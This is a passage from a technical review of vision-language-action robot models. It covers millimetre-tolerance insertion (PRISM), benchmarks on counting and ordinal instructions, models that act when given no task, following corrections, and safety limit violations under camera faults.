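Checking works very well at 100 steps, but at 1,000 nearly every plan the checker accepts is invalid, and more sampling does not help. To handle longer tasks, the planner must use the results of the checks to improve its next proposals, and the share of valid proposals must grow fast enough. Soh and Lim prove that if this share grows only as a fixed power of the number of rounds, the rounds needed still increase exponentially with the length of the task. If it grows by a constant factor each round, the rounds needed increase only in proportion to the length, although the checker's error rate must still be low enough for that many rounds.

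One way to achieve this is to check unfinished plans, since rejecting a bad beginning also rules out every plan that starts with it. Another is to check a long task in sections. With the same model and checker, a robot completes 1,000 steps validly 89% of the time if it checks ten steps at a time, compared with 0.4% if it checks only the whole plan. This calculation assumes that the checker is as accurate on a section as on a whole plan and that the robot can continue after each accepted section.

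The benefit depends heavily on the checker. If it missed 24% of failures and rejected 9% of successes, as Guardian did, the 89% would fall to 6%. The model and the checker may also make related errors. If both misjudge where the bottle is, the checker will tend to approve the plans that hit it.

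## Tolerances of a millimetre or less

A plug entering a socket leaves a robot arm almost no room for error, unlike the bottle in the earlier example. In *PRISM*, Yue, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated the tolerance at each stage of a two-armed robot's job. One gripper opens 94 millimetres wide to pick up a cable 6.5 millimetres thick, so the gripper can be almost 44 millimetres off centre. Passing the cable to the other gripper allows an error of 10 millimetres. The plug on the end measures 21.6 by 6.7 millimetres and its socket 22 by 7, which leaves 0.15 millimetres on each side in the tighter direction if the plug is straight.

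When a robot tightens a screw, the screwdriver bit has to line up with the screw and stay pressed against it. Stacking plates depends mainly on height, because a plate released too high drops and one lowered too far pushes into the plate below.

### The precision barrier

Suppose a gripper always points straight down, so that a command has four numbers, three for position and one for rotation about the vertical axis. To lower a square peg into a square hole, the robot must get the two horizontal position numbers and the rotation almost exactly right, and only the height can vary. The valid commands therefore form a thin tube around a line in the four-dimensional command space.

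Soh and Lim analyse tubes of this kind. If a command has *d* numbers, of which *k* can vary freely, and the tolerance is δ, the volume of the tube shrinks in proportion to δ^(*d*−*k*). With *P* for the highest probability density that the model reaches inside the tube, and *C* for a constant that depends on the tube's shape, the hallucination rate satisfies

*H* ≥ 1 − *C* · δ^(*d*−*k*) · *P*

They call this the precision barrier, and it applies even when there is only one route.

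For the peg, *d* − *k* is 3, so a tolerance ten times tighter makes the tube 1,000 times smaller. The model's commands must then be 1,000 times denser inside the tube to keep the same limit on success. If the errors in the three constrained numbers are independent and normally distributed, and the tolerance is two standard deviations, the peg goes in 87% of the time. With the same errors and a tolerance ten times tighter, it goes in 0.4% of the time.

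"Hallucination" has a broader meaning here than before, because it now includes ordinary near misses. An eraser that stops 2 millimetres above a whiteboard breaks no law of physics, but it counts as a hallucination because it lies outside the tube.

### Collapse, fold or hallucinate

A generative model starts from widely spread noise and can concentrate its commands in two ways. It can collapse a large region of noise into a small region of commands, or fold the noise so that many separate regions lead to the same commands. If it does too little of either, it hallucinates. Soh and Lim express this trilemma as

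*N* · σ^(−*d*) ≥ (1 − η) / (*C* ρ) · δ^(−(*d*−*k*))

*N* is the largest number of noise values that lead to the same command in the tube. σ is the strongest local shrinkage, so σ = 0.1 means some distances shrink to a tenth of their original size. ρ is the highest density of the noise, and η is the hallucination rate the user will accept.

In theory, flow matching cannot fold, because each command traces back to a single noise value. It has to collapse, but it can do so gradually. If one step halves distances in all four dimensions of the peg example, it makes the commands 2⁴ = 16 times denser. A thousandfold increase therefore takes about 2.5 such steps, and a millionfold increase, for a tolerance 100 times tighter, takes five. In general, if no step shrinks distances by more than a factor λ, the number of steps *K* must satisfy

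*K* ≥ [ (*d* − *k*) · log(1/δ) + constant ] / [ *d* · log(1/λ) ]

The tolerance enters only through its logarithm. This is a minimum, and a model with enough steps can still miss.

Soh and Lim trained flow-matching and diffusion models on simulated grasps of a mug. Each grasp is described by seven numbers but has only two degrees of freedom, the angle around the mug and the height. The hallucination rate rose sharply when the tolerance was tightened. With more steps, each step needed to shrink distances less.

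In principle, flow matching can overcome the barrier. In the bottle example, the ideal velocity was (*m* − *x*) / (1 − τ), where *m* is an average of the demonstrated actions. The last of ten steps starts at τ = 0.9 and changes *x* by 0.1 · (*m* − *x*) / 0.1, which takes it exactly to *m*. If all the demonstrations agree, every noise value ends at the same command, so an ideally trained model's distribution would be as dense as any tolerance requires. Aim is the harder problem, because a model that always puts the plug 1 millimetre too far left has a very dense distribution but never succeeds.

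### How PRISM changes the training

Imitation training penalises an error equally whether it happens in open space or at the socket. Yue and colleagues measure errors relative to the tolerance and square them, so that the same error counts 100 times as much when the tolerance is ten times tighter. Alignment also takes up only a small part of each recording. Their method, PRISM, leaves π0.5's network as it is and changes the training in three ways:

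1. Before training, a program gives every frame of a demonstration a precision score ρ between 0 and 1. The score is high when the arms move slowly, compared with the rest of the recording, while a gripper holds something. It is lower while a gripper is closing quickly.
2. During training, frames with a high score get more weight in the flow-matching loss, mainly near the end of the path from noise to action.
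3. A small extra network learns to predict the score from the backbone's output. This trains the backbone to represent visual signs that a movement needs precision. The team removes the extra network after training, so the robot computes its movements exactly as before.

With the settings for the plug, and τ = 1 for the finished action as before, the weight is approximately

*w* = 1 + 3 ρ τ² (1 − e^(−*s*)), where *s* = τ² *r*² / (1 − τ)²

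and *r* is the typical size of the normalised commands in the chunk. The term with *s* keeps the weight low while noise still hides the action. For ρ = 1 and *r* = 0.5, the weight is 1.2 halfway along the path and 3.4 at τ = 0.9. A frame with a score of 0 always has a weight of 1.

To test whether training should emphasise the end of the path, Yue and colleagues added equal disturbances to π0.5's velocities in each fifth of the path. Disturbances in the last fifth changed the finished command most, at every stage of the plug task. A collapsing map should behave this way, because later steps shrink early errors but not late ones. The original π0.5 training emphasises the start of the path instead.

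The score is only a proxy for the tolerance, which the program never measures. An operator may also slow down because a cup is full or because they are hesitant.

### Connectors and screws on a real robot

The team trained π0.5 on three tasks, with 500 demonstrations of each. In the first, the robot picks up the cable, passes it to the other arm and plugs it into a motor drive. In the second, it joins three pairs of connectors, one after another. In the third, it picks up a cordless screwdriver, turns it bit-down using both grippers, tightens a screw and puts the tool back.

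They compared PRISM with ordinary training and with DAgger, a method that adds demonstrations of how to correct the robot's own mistakes (100 more per task). Each version had 20 trials per task:

| Task | Tightest tolerance | π0.5 | π0.5 with DAgger | π0.5 with PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug into motor drive | 0.15 mm | 35% | 65% | 95% |
| Three connector pairs | 0.1 mm | 35% | 60% | 80% |
| Screw | 0.2 mm | 45% | 70% | 85% |

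In total, PRISM succeeded in 52 of 60 trials, DAgger in 39 and ordinary training in 23. Gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance, although the three-trial difference between PRISM and DAgger on the screw could be.

In the cable and screwdriver tasks, the DAgger version failed mostly at the last stage. It picked up the cable and handed it over in all 20 trials but inserted the plug in only 13. It picked up the screwdriver in 20 trials, turned it in 19 and tightened the screw in 14. Factors other than clearance also matter, since this version joined the connectors with 0.1 millimetres of clearance in 15 trials and a pair with 0.2 millimetres in 14.

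Even PRISM does not place the plug to within 0.15 millimetres on every try. In successful trials, it took an average of 2.1 pushes to insert the plug, compared with 4.1 for ordinary π0.5. Much of the success comes from trying again with new images. The precision barrier does not cover these retries because it is a result about a single draw.

Adding the parts of PRISM one at a time raised success on the plug task from 35% to 45% with the extra network, then to 70% with the precision score as a weight, 85% with the emphasis on the end of the path, and 95% with the noise term. Some of these gains represent only two or three more successful trials. The 95% may be slightly optimistic because the team tried five weighting strengths on this task and chose the best, though the worst still reached 80%.

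The objects' fixed starting places on the workbench are a more important limit. The experiment shows that π0.5 can learn submillimetre work in a familiar layout, but not that it could plug in a cable wherever someone leaves it. PRISM did not make π0.5 worse at general tasks. The model's average rose from 96.9% to 97.5% on LIBERO and from 76% to 88% on ten tasks from RLBench, another simulated benchmark.

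### Errors of height and placement

Height errors also spoil everyday tasks with looser tolerances. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LaST0*, present a VLA that predicts a compact summary of future images, three-dimensional shapes and robot positions before it acts. They describe three typical failures on real robots:

- an arm did not lower an eraser until it was flush with the whiteboard, and left part of the drawing;
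- an arm misjudged the height and position for stacking a plate, hit the plate below and knocked it out of place;
- a robotic hand stopped short of a drawer handle and pulled on nothing.

Liu and colleagues give no distances, so these cases show the kind of error but not its size. LaST0 still succeeded more often than π0.5 on all three tasks, at 73% against 60% for wiping, 67% against 47% for the plates and 87% against 67% for the drawer. It learned about three-dimensional shape in training but has only ordinary camera images when it runs. Predicting geometry seems to help without letting the arm measure the last few millimetres reliably. In the eraser case, Liu and colleagues add that the arm had too little visual feedback about whether the drawing was gone.

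### An early comparison with conventional control

Conventional robot software calculates a path from measured positions. In 2025, Kemple, in *Evaluating Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotic Manipulation*, a master's thesis at the University of Washington, compared such a system with OpenVLA on the same small arm. The task was to put a wooden block on a paper dot. The conventional program found the block with a depth camera and then followed a fixed sequence of movements. Each system had ten trials:

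| | OpenVLA | Conventional program |
|---|---|---|
| Completed trials | 9 | 10 |
| Average offset from the dot | 54.4 mm | 3.2 mm |
| Repeatability radius (spread) | 95.3 mm | 13.5 mm |
| Average time | 64 s | 14 s |

The offset is the length of the average error vector, so misses in opposite directions cancel out. For both systems, a typical miss was therefore larger than the offset. Kemple measured positions by hand on graph paper, to within 1 or 2 millimetres in each direction, which matters little for a gap of 51 millimetres. OpenVLA's rounding of commands can't explain the gap either, because it amounts to only a fraction of a millimetre at this scale.

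The result is now mainly of historical interest. OpenVLA dates from 2024, and Kemple used it without any training on the task or the workspace, whereas the conventional program had been tuned for both. The thesis is still useful for showing the drawbacks of the conventional program, which needed a full recalibration if someone bumped the table or moved the camera slightly. The program also measured the scene only once, before moving, so it could not react if the gripper nudged the block. OpenVLA recovered from a poor grasp in one trial, but in its failed trial the arm carried on as if it held the block.

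### Training, touch or a separate controller

PRISM's main advantage is that it needs no new sensors. Another way to improve the training is reinforcement learning, in which the robot practises and training strengthens the movements that lead to success, so a plug that just misses no longer counts as nearly right. Physical Intelligence's RLT method adds this kind of practice to a trained VLA, and the company applied it to driving a tiny M3 screw, fastening zip ties and plugging in ethernet and power cables.

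Touch and force sensors supply information that a camera may lack, especially once the gripper hides the point of contact. *Touch begins where vision ends* (2025) presents a system that uses vision to reach the object and touch for the precise part of the task. Removing the touch input lowered its success rate by 40% on average. *VE2VF* (Kowalski, Li and Lee, 2026) goes further by using a policy with vision to train a second policy that works without it, because policies with vision tend to depend on the visual conditions they were trained in. According to the paper, the training takes place entirely in the real world, with human help, and is meant to produce a policy that can handle several variants of a task.

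PRISM's results show that touch is not always necessary at a tolerance of 0.15 millimetres. But its robot had a wrist camera with a view of the plug and socket, and the layout was fixed. Touch probably matters more when the robot lacks such a view or the layout varies.

The third option is to let the VLA bring the plug close and have a conventional controller finish the job. Soh and Lim suggest something similar, a low-level controller that moves the VLA's proposed command back into the valid tube. Under their scaling, loosening the VLA's tolerance from 0.15 to 10 millimetres, a factor of 67, would reduce the necessary density by a factor of about 300,000 with three constrained dimensions. At 10 millimetres, the DAgger version of π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 20 handovers.

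The controller would have to respond to contact, for example by pressing lightly and shifting the plug until it slips in. A program like Kemple's, which relies on positions measured in advance, would miss the socket by millimetres. Someone has to write and adjust the routine for each type of part. For a factory that fits the same connector all day, such a routine is probably the most dependable choice. A household robot would need one for every plug, lid and drawer, so better training and touch are more promising there.

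## Spa-Bench: instructions that contain a number

Spa-Bench, which Tien-Smith and colleagues released in October 2026, tests whether VLAs can act on instructions such as "leave exactly one object in the bowl" on a real SO-101 arm. The number is part of the instruction, unlike the clearance of a socket, so the model only has to compare it with what the cameras show.

### Familiar parts in new combinations

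The benchmark has six tasks with 200 demonstrations each. Two involve numbers. In the counting task, the robot has to leave a given number of objects in a bowl, and in the ordinal task it has to pick, for example, the third object from the left. The other four concern an object's state (such as an upside-down cup), its relative size, its position relative to another object, and where to put it down.

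Three models, all fine-tuned on the demonstrations, completed 900 rollouts each: π0.5, MolmoAct2 and a version of GR00T N1.7 whose language model stayed frozen during fine-tuning. Two others, tested only on familiar combinations, added 192 rollouts, for a total of 2,892. Of these two, VLA-0 failed all 72 of its rollouts and a fully fine-tuned GR00T succeeded in 25 of 120.

A robot may fail an unfamiliar instruction because the object, the word or the movement is new to it. Tien-Smith and colleagues tried to rule out these explanations by building the tests from familiar parts. For each task, they made a grid pairing concepts with objects or movements, and left some pairs out of the training instructions. The counting grid pairs target counts of zero, one, two and three with "add" and "remove". The two withheld pairs are reaching a count of one by removing an object and reaching a count of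 three by adding an object.

In the first of these cases, the bowl holds two objects and the instruction asks for exactly one, so the robot has to take one out. In the demonstrations, the robot always put an object in when the goal was one, and took objects out only under a different goal. It has practised the movement under an instruction that names the object to move, so only the pairing of "one" with removal is new.

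In-distribution (ID) trials use combinations from the training instructions, and out-of-distribution (OOD) trials use the withheld ones. The team repeated 20 of the 50 OOD scenes per task with a direct instruction, such as "Move the crushed Coke can into the bowl", which requires the same movement but no spatial reasoning. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| | GR00T N1.7 | π0.5 | MolmoAct2 |
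|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, ID | 67.5 | 68.3 | 73.3 |
| All tasks, OOD | 44.3 | 40.7 | 52.0 |
| Repeated scenes, OOD instruction | 41.7 | 45.0 | 60.8 |
| Repeated scenes, direct instruction | 81.7 | 83.3 | 89.2 |
| Counting, ID | 60 | 55 | 60 |
| Counting, OOD | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Counting, direct instruction | 60 | 55 | 80 |
| Ordinal position, ID | 45 | 35 | 50 |
| Ordinal position, OOD | 42 | 46 | 54 |
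| Ordinal position, direct instruction | 95 | 100 | 85 |

In the repeated scenes, the direct instruction raised success by 28.3 to 40.0 percentage points, so the arm could usually make the movement, and much of the difficulty was working out which movement was meant. Counting accounts for a good part of the drop from ID to OOD. The models lose 21 to 28 points across all six tasks, but 14 to 22 without counting.

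### Standing still in front of the bowl

Each model failed all 50 of its out-of-distribution counting trials, though with so few trials its true success rate could still be as high as 7%. In 148 of the 150 failures, the arm never started the task, so the models were not miscounting in the ordinary sense, such as by taking out two objects when one was enough.

The ID results don't prove that the models can count either, because a model could have passed most of the ID trials by learning which movement goes with which number word. In the training instructions, zero and three always went with removing an object, and one always went with adding an object. Only a goal of two required the robot to look at the bowl to decide whether to add or remove.

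But that habit alone would have made the arm add an object when the bowl held two and the goal was one. The arm stood still instead, so the contents of the bowl must have had some influence. The two withheld cells, which both start with two objects in the bowl, may explain why. If every counting demonstration moved a single object, a bowl with two objects appeared under a counting instruction only at the end of a demonstration, when the job was done. The models may have learned to treat that scene as finished. Tien-Smith and colleagues don't test this explanation.

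Pauses at the start of the recordings are a less likely cause. After some models stayed at the starting position in early runs, the team cut these pauses from GR00T's training data, yet GR00T stood still in at least 48 of 50 trials.

When the bowl already held the right number of objects, the models correctly stayed still in 80 to 85% of trials. This doesn't show that they counted, because models that also stay still when the number is wrong would get the same score. The task of placing one object beside another had a proper control for this. The models stayed still in 75 to 95% of trials when the objects were already placed as requested, but corrected the placement in only 5 to 15% of trials when it was wrong.

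In other tasks, when the instruction asked for a position that did not exist, such as the fourth object in a row of three, the same three models moved the arm in all 20 trials instead of staying still. They did the same when no object was in the requested state. Whether the arm moved therefore depended mostly on the type of task.

### The third object from the left

The models failed differently on the ordinal task. The arm moved, but in 74 of 79 OOD failures it went for the wrong object. The main problem was that the models had not properly learned the ordinal words, since they succeeded about as often on withheld combinations as on familiar ones. The rows contained two to four objects, so picking one at random would be right 25 to 50% of the time, which is not much worse than the models did. When the instruction named the object, the models were right in at least 85% of trials.

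The demonstrations may be partly to blame. In rows of three, the target was always at one end. A model could fit much of this data by learning to go to the left or right end of the row.

The arm had the same trouble choosing between similar objects. In 75 of 77 out-of-distribution failures of the object-state task, it took an object of the right type in the wrong state, such as the upright cup when it was told to take the upside-down one. In Emukpere and colleagues' simulated grasping experiments, cutting the number of objects on the table from five to two didn't help SmolVLA find the right one. Success rose substantially only when a single object was left.

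### Knowing when not to act

These models generally move even when there is nothing valid to do. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured this in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, using LIBERO's Goal suite, where ten tasks share one scene. They ran six models from 200 starting scenes and changed only the instruction. They counted a rollout as "not started" if the arm stayed within 5 centimetres of its starting point, touched nothing and completed no task.

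With an empty instruction, every model moved the arm in every rollout. Five of the six completed one of the scene's tasks in 30.5 to 94.0% of rollouts. π0.5 had the highest figure, and it usually put the bowl on the plate. Grant and colleagues found that π0.5's success in the same suite fell to 5.8% with an empty instruction. Jang and colleagues also measured a low success rate, 9.0%, when they counted only the task that belonged to the scene. The arm was completing a different task, which the standard measure scores the same as not moving at all.

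Two GR00T models also received instructions that no robot arm could carry out, such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red". Both moved every time, and they completed some ordinary task in 61% and 73% of rollouts. When the instruction asked for a different but feasible task, they did that task in 92% and 96% of rollouts. Jang and colleagues conclude that language selects the task but does not control whether the arm starts. They trace this to the training data, in which every demonstration ends with a completed task. Some developers also delete the frames in which the robot doesn't move. In Spa-Bench's counting trials, however, the arm stood still when it should have moved.

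The simplest remedy Jang and colleagues tried was to put "if no task is given do not move" in front of the instruction. It stopped none of the six models, and SmolVLA's success on valid instructions fell from 75.5% to 1.0%.

A gate that checks whether the instruction affects the planned actions worked better. Before the first movement, the program generates two action chunks from the same images and noise, one with the instruction and one without. If the chunks are nearly the same, the arm stays still. For one GR00T model, the typical difference was about 0.2 for "do something" or "xxx" and 2.7 for a real instruction, with the threshold at 1.2. In five of the six models, the gate kept the arm still in at least 96% of rollouts without a real task and wrongly blocked at most 5% of valid instructions.

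With π0.5, however, the gate blocked 22% of valid instructions and let "xxx" through 34% of the time. It often blocked, among others, the task π0.5 does by default, where the correct instruction changes the planned movement little. The gate also cannot detect whether a task is possible, so an instruction to eat the cream cheese can pass if it changes the planned movement enough.

The third remedy was further training in which 15% of the examples had an empty or meaningless instruction and a target of no movement. Across three training runs and 1,800 rollouts with such instructions, the arm never completed a task and hardly ever touched anything. It did drift, and in two of the three runs it often ended up more than 5 centimetres from where it started. When the instruction named an object that was not in the scene, the arm moved every time and completed some task in 66 to 70% of rollouts,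 about as often as without the extra training. The model had learned to recognise empty instructions, which is easier than learning what the robot can do. Song and colleagues' refusal training does cover absent objects, but its six kinds of defect don't include impossible counts or positions.

### Counting repetitions

"Lift the bowl three times" is a harder instruction than "Leave one object in the bowl", because a camera can see how many objects remain, but the bowl looks the same after the first lift as after the third. In *VLA-REPLICA*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) included three such repetition tasks in a benchmark of ten. The benchmark uses an SO-101 arm inside a photographer's light box, and the whole set-up costs about $1,050. They trained seven models on 50 demonstrations per task and gave each model five familiar and five new variants of the repetition tasks.

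According to Huang and colleagues, the models were trained on shaking a pepper pot once and three times. When asked for two shakes, they kept shaking and failed to put the pot back. But the task list includes a two-shake trial among the familiar ones, so two may not have been a new number. π0.5 scored 40% on the new pepper variants, but if the trials follow the order of the task list, its two successes were one and three shakes onto a plate of a new colour. No model managed four or five shakes in those trials.

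The other two tasks are a cleaner test. The models learned to lift a bowl or press a button one or three times, then had to do it two, four or five times. The four VLAs among the seven models succeeded in 7 of 40 trials with familiar numbers and 1 of 40 with new ones. Because they did poorly even with familiar numbers, an individual model's drop to 0% is weaker evidence of trouble with new numbers than it looks.

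A short calculation shows why even familiar numbers are hard for a model that sees only the present, as π0.5 does. A demonstration of three lifts contains three moments when the bowl is back on the table. At two of them the person lifts it again, and at the third the person stops. If the three moments look identical, the best the model can learn is to continue with a probability of 2/3 each time. The chance of exactly three lifts is then

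(2/3) · (2/3) · (1/3) = 4/27

or about 15%. The chance of more than five lifts is 13%, which fits the picture of a robot that goes on shaking. No other fixed probability does better for three lifts, and for two lifts the best possible result is 25%. A real model may do somewhat better if the bowl shifts a little each time, since this gives it a clue to how often it has lifted the bowl.

### Corrections: further left, a little lower

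People often correct a movement without giving a number, as in "move further to the right before closing the gripper". In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (October 2026), Park, Kim and colleagues tested in simulation whether such corrections change what the arm does. They collected 684 failed rollouts from five VLAs, including π0. A general vision-language model watched each failure and wrote a one- or two-sentence correction. It then wrote an inverted version, replacing "right" with "left" and "down" with "up".

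Retrying with different random noise and no correction rescued 20.9% of the failures. Adding the correction rescued 10.2%, and adding the inverted correction rescued 8.2%. A neutral sentence of similar length, which asked the robot to follow the instruction and succeed, rescued 19.7%, so the extra words were not harmful in themselves. In a manual check of 50 corrections, 44 identified the real cause of the failure.

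Success is an indirect measure, so Park and colleagues also compared the arm's paths under the two opposite corrections. If "further right" has any effect, its path should lie to the right of the path for "further left". It did in 53% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The median separation in the requested direction was 0.21 centimetres. This is the distance between the paths for two opposite requests, so either request alone would shift the path by less.

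The likely cause is again the training data. A typical demonstration has a single instruction, which stays the same while the arm moves left, down and up. Park and colleagues divided 43,771 demonstrations into segments and had a language model write a sentence for each, for example telling the arm to lower its gripper to a spoon and then close it. After training on these sentences, the arm followed the requested direction in 84% of cases, and the median separation grew to 1.74 centimetres. The improvement came from the new sentences, since models that had the same extra training with the original instructions stayed at 53%.

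After retraining, the arm moved in the correct direction but did not succeed more often. The retrained models recovered from 12.1% of failures when given a correction and 14.4% when they just tried again. A correction like "further right" does not specify a distance, and a movement of 1.74 centimetres may be too short for one grasp and too long for another.

The gain was also limited to the kind of language in the new sentences, most of which described a direction of motion. In a second test, only the instruction contained the information needed for the task. For example, an invisible barrier stood on one side of a carrot, and the instruction specified which side to approach from. Every successful rollout of every model passed over the barrier. When the instruction specified the green or orange end of the carrot, or the near or far half of a towel, the retrained models chose correctly no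 more often than chance.

### Distances, angles and speeds

Few published tests give a VLA instructions that specify a distance, angle or speed. Park and colleagues deliberately left numerical quantities out of the sentences they added. *LA4VLA* (2026) scores from −1 to 1 how well a predicted movement matches an instructed direction, but this does not specify how far the arm should go. π0.7's speed labels are numbers, but they apply to a whole recording rather than a single movement.

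The closest thing to a direct test of instructions that contain a number is in *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2026), a memory benchmark of 90 simulated tasks, each with 250 successful demonstrations. One group of tasks states a target angle in the instruction, and another states how many control steps the robot must wait. At ten steps a second, 50 steps would be five seconds. The team fine-tuned π0.5 on 14 of the 90 tasks, none of which has an angle or a step count in its instruction, so there is no result for π0.5 on the tasks that do.

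It is therefore unknown how far a current VLA would move if asked to move 5 centimetres. The other results here give little reason to expect accuracy, because the models had trouble with "one", "third" and "further right", and a distance in centimetres also requires a scale. A useful experiment would train a model on only 2 and 8 centimetre movements, then ask it for 2, 4 and 8 centimetres from the same starting scene. When asked for 4, a model that had learned the scale would move about 4 centimetres, while one that had memorised the two training movements would repeat one of them.

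### Memory or an outside counter

The obvious way to help a model keep track of repetitions is to give it a memory. Cherepanov and colleagues report that, in a related project, adding a module that carries 64 tokens from one step to the next raised OpenVLA-OFT's average success from 42% to 84% on five tasks from its training and from 7% to 23% on 18 tasks it had not trained on. These results concern memory in general. They show that a model can learn to carry information forward, but the low success on new tasks suggests that it learns what to remember task by task.

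By contrast, π0.5 without memory did no better than guessing on the seven tasks where it had to choose among hidden or remembered options. It succeeded in 33 of 140 rollouts, while random choice with perfect execution would succeed in about 35. The earlier frames that π0.7 receives could help with slow repetitions, but a quick shake might fall between two frames.

The alternative is to leave the counting to other software, but a general video model would be a poor choice for counting repetitions. Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026), in *RepProbe*, asked seven such models how many times an action was repeated in a video clip. For one to six repetitions, the two strongest models came within one of the right answer only about 62% of the time. For 14 to 20 repetitions, the best model did so 22% of the time, compared with 66% for a program built for counting. When a model's answer was wrong, a simple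 classifier could often read the correct count from the model's internal vectors, so part of the problem is turning that information into an answer. Jiang and colleagues found a similar gap in VLAs.

A robot's joint readings are a better source than video for counting lifts, since they record each lift as a rise and fall of the gripper. A few lines of code could count these and prompt the VLA to lift once more or to stop. Huang and colleagues did not try this approach, which would also reduce the task to single lifts that need no memory.

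Counting objects in a bowl is easier for a general model. *Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine vision-language models on pictures of black dots, and all of them were accurate up to four. Accuracy was lower on photographs, at 59 to 92% for two to ten objects. Letting the models mark each object with a numbered tag rarely improved the count, so such tools are probably unnecessary for a bowl with three objects.

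Such a model could count the objects in the bowl, compare that number with the request and give the VLA a direct instruction to take out a particular object. The full π0.5 system might do something like this with its subtask prediction, but Spa-Bench used the downloadable version. Direct instructions succeeded in 55 to 80% of trials on the counting scenes, which suggests that even with a perfect outside counter, the robot would fail at least one trial in five until it got better at handling the objects.

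## Motions that break the robot's physical limits

A VLA can learn a joint's top speed only from its demonstrations, unlike a count, which the instruction states. In 150 simulated rollouts with normal camera images, π0.5 never drove a joint of the Franka arm faster than the manufacturer allows. Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, tested what happens when a camera fails.

### A black image and a frozen one

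π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 were each trained on LIBERO's demonstrations in two versions, one that receives the arm's own readings (the gripper's position, angle and opening) and one that does not. The simulated robot has one camera facing the scene and another on its wrist, and in each test one of the two failed. The failed camera's image either went black, as when a hand covers the lens, or froze at the moment of the fault, as when a connection hangs.

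The table shows results for π0.5 with the arm's readings, as percentages of 150 rollouts on the Spatial suite. The fault was present from the start. "Object moved" means something other than the target moved more than 2 centimetres. "Sustained force" means more than 100 newtons (N) for at least five control steps, about a quarter of a second. "Overspeed" means at least one joint exceeded its published speed limit.

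| Camera input | Success | Object moved | Sustained force | Overspeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Scene camera black | 23.3 | 14.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Scene camera frozen | 2.7 | 39.3 | 36.7 | 85.3 |
| Wrist camera black | 21.3 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0.0 | 42.7 | 36.0 | 38.0 |

Failed rollouts usually run longer than successful ones, which may explain part of the gap because the robot has more time to break a limit. GR00T without the arm's readings gives a fairer comparison because it failed every rollout, whether the wrist camera's image was black or frozen. It broke a speed limit in 18% of rollouts with a black image and 90% with a frozen one.

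This probably happens because these models command displacements. A frozen image shows the same distance to the target however far the arm has moved, so the model keeps commanding the same movement. With a frozen wrist camera, the commands pointed in almost exactly the same direction as in normal rollouts for the first 20 steps. By steps 50 to 79, the two sets of commands had almost nothing in common, perhaps because a normal arm has turned towards the plate by then. A black image, by contrast, made the arm move less.

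Blackout did more harm once the gripper had closed. When the wrist image went black at that point, π0.5 without the arm's readings dropped the object in 28.7% of rollouts and GR00T without them in 42.7%, compared with 6.7% for both when the image froze. With the readings, the blackout figures were 4.0% and 6.7%. The arm's readings helped the robot keep hold of the object here, whereas joint readings contributed to false completion in Li and colleagues' cup experiment.

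The overspeed takes time to develop. When the wrist camera failed after the gripper closed, the share of rollouts with overspeed was up to 57 percentage points higher with a frozen image than with a blacked-out one, but the gap was below 5 points in the first 50 steps (2.5 seconds). A simple program that stops the arm when a camera sends the same frame several times in a row should therefore prevent most of the overspeed.

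Suh and colleagues instead tried to keep the robot working. Training π0.5 with a black image in 20% of the examples raised its success rate from 2.7% to 53.0% when the scene camera froze. They also replaced the faulty camera's tokens with their average over the training images, which requires no retraining. When the scene camera's image was black, this raised the success rate from 22.7% to 64.7%, but the share of rollouts in which another object moved also rose, from 6.7% to 13.3%.

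### What a controller does with an impossible command

A joint has limits on angle, speed, torque and acceleration. Acceleration and torque are linked, because the motor needs torque to speed up the arm as well as to hold it against gravity.

Suppose a joint can turn at up to 2 radians a second and new targets arrive 50 times a second. Each target can then be at most 0.04 radians from the last. If one action chunk ends at 0.50 radians and the next begins at 0.60, the jump requires a speed of 5 radians a second. A motion within the speed limit can still exceed the acceleration limit. With a limit of 10 radians per second squared, the joint needs 0.2 seconds, or ten commands, to reach full speed from rest.

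A motion controller usually enforces speed and joint-range limits before any command reaches the motors (Valle, Lu and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*). Some controllers clip the command to the nearest permitted value. Others reject it, as Zhou and colleagues' two-armed system did, or stop the arm with an error.

Clipping each movement to the controller's limit protects the motors and gears, but it can change the path. Suppose the gripper should pass a bottle by moving 4 centimetres left and 2 centimetres forward, but the controller allows only 2 centimetres per step in each direction. The clipped command moves it 2 centimetres left and 2 centimetres forward, which sends the gripper more directly towards the bottle. Halving both movements would have kept the direction. Even a command within every limit can make the arm hit something,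 because the limits don't account for the objects around it.

Suh and colleagues tested π0.5 on a real WidowX arm. The controller clipped the size of each step and kept every joint at least one degree inside its hardware limit. With normal camera images, the arm put a block in a bowl in all ten trials without touching anything else. When the scene camera's image was black, it succeeded in nine trials but touched another object in two of those nine. It succeeded in five trials when the scene camera's image was frozen, and in none when the wrist camera's image was black or frozen.

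Freezing brought the joints closer to their limits in simulation, but did not do so consistently on the real robot. This is possibly because the WidowX model outputs target angles, so the same picture tends to produce the same target, whereas a repeated displacement pushes the arm further each time.

### Completing a task with a violation

Collisions also happen when every camera works. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, recorded 24 models on the standard tasks of LIBERO and the simulated kitchen RoboCasa-365, and checked each rollout for violations. A rollout has a violation if at any moment

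- a contact force reaches 200 N, with separate checks for the arm against furniture, a held object against furniture, and any contact at all;
- an object other than the target is 5 millimetres or more from where it started;
- a held object tilts by 15 degrees or more while the arm carries it;
- a held object slips 2 centimetres down in the gripper;
- the torque in a joint reaches 87 newton metres, the Franka Panda's limit for the four joints nearest its base;
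- the arm touches itself.

Each check applies only to tasks where it makes sense. For example, the task of putting a bottle in a wine rack has no tilt check because the bottle has to be tilted. The 200 N figure comes from a standard for contact with people, though the simulated scenes contain no people.

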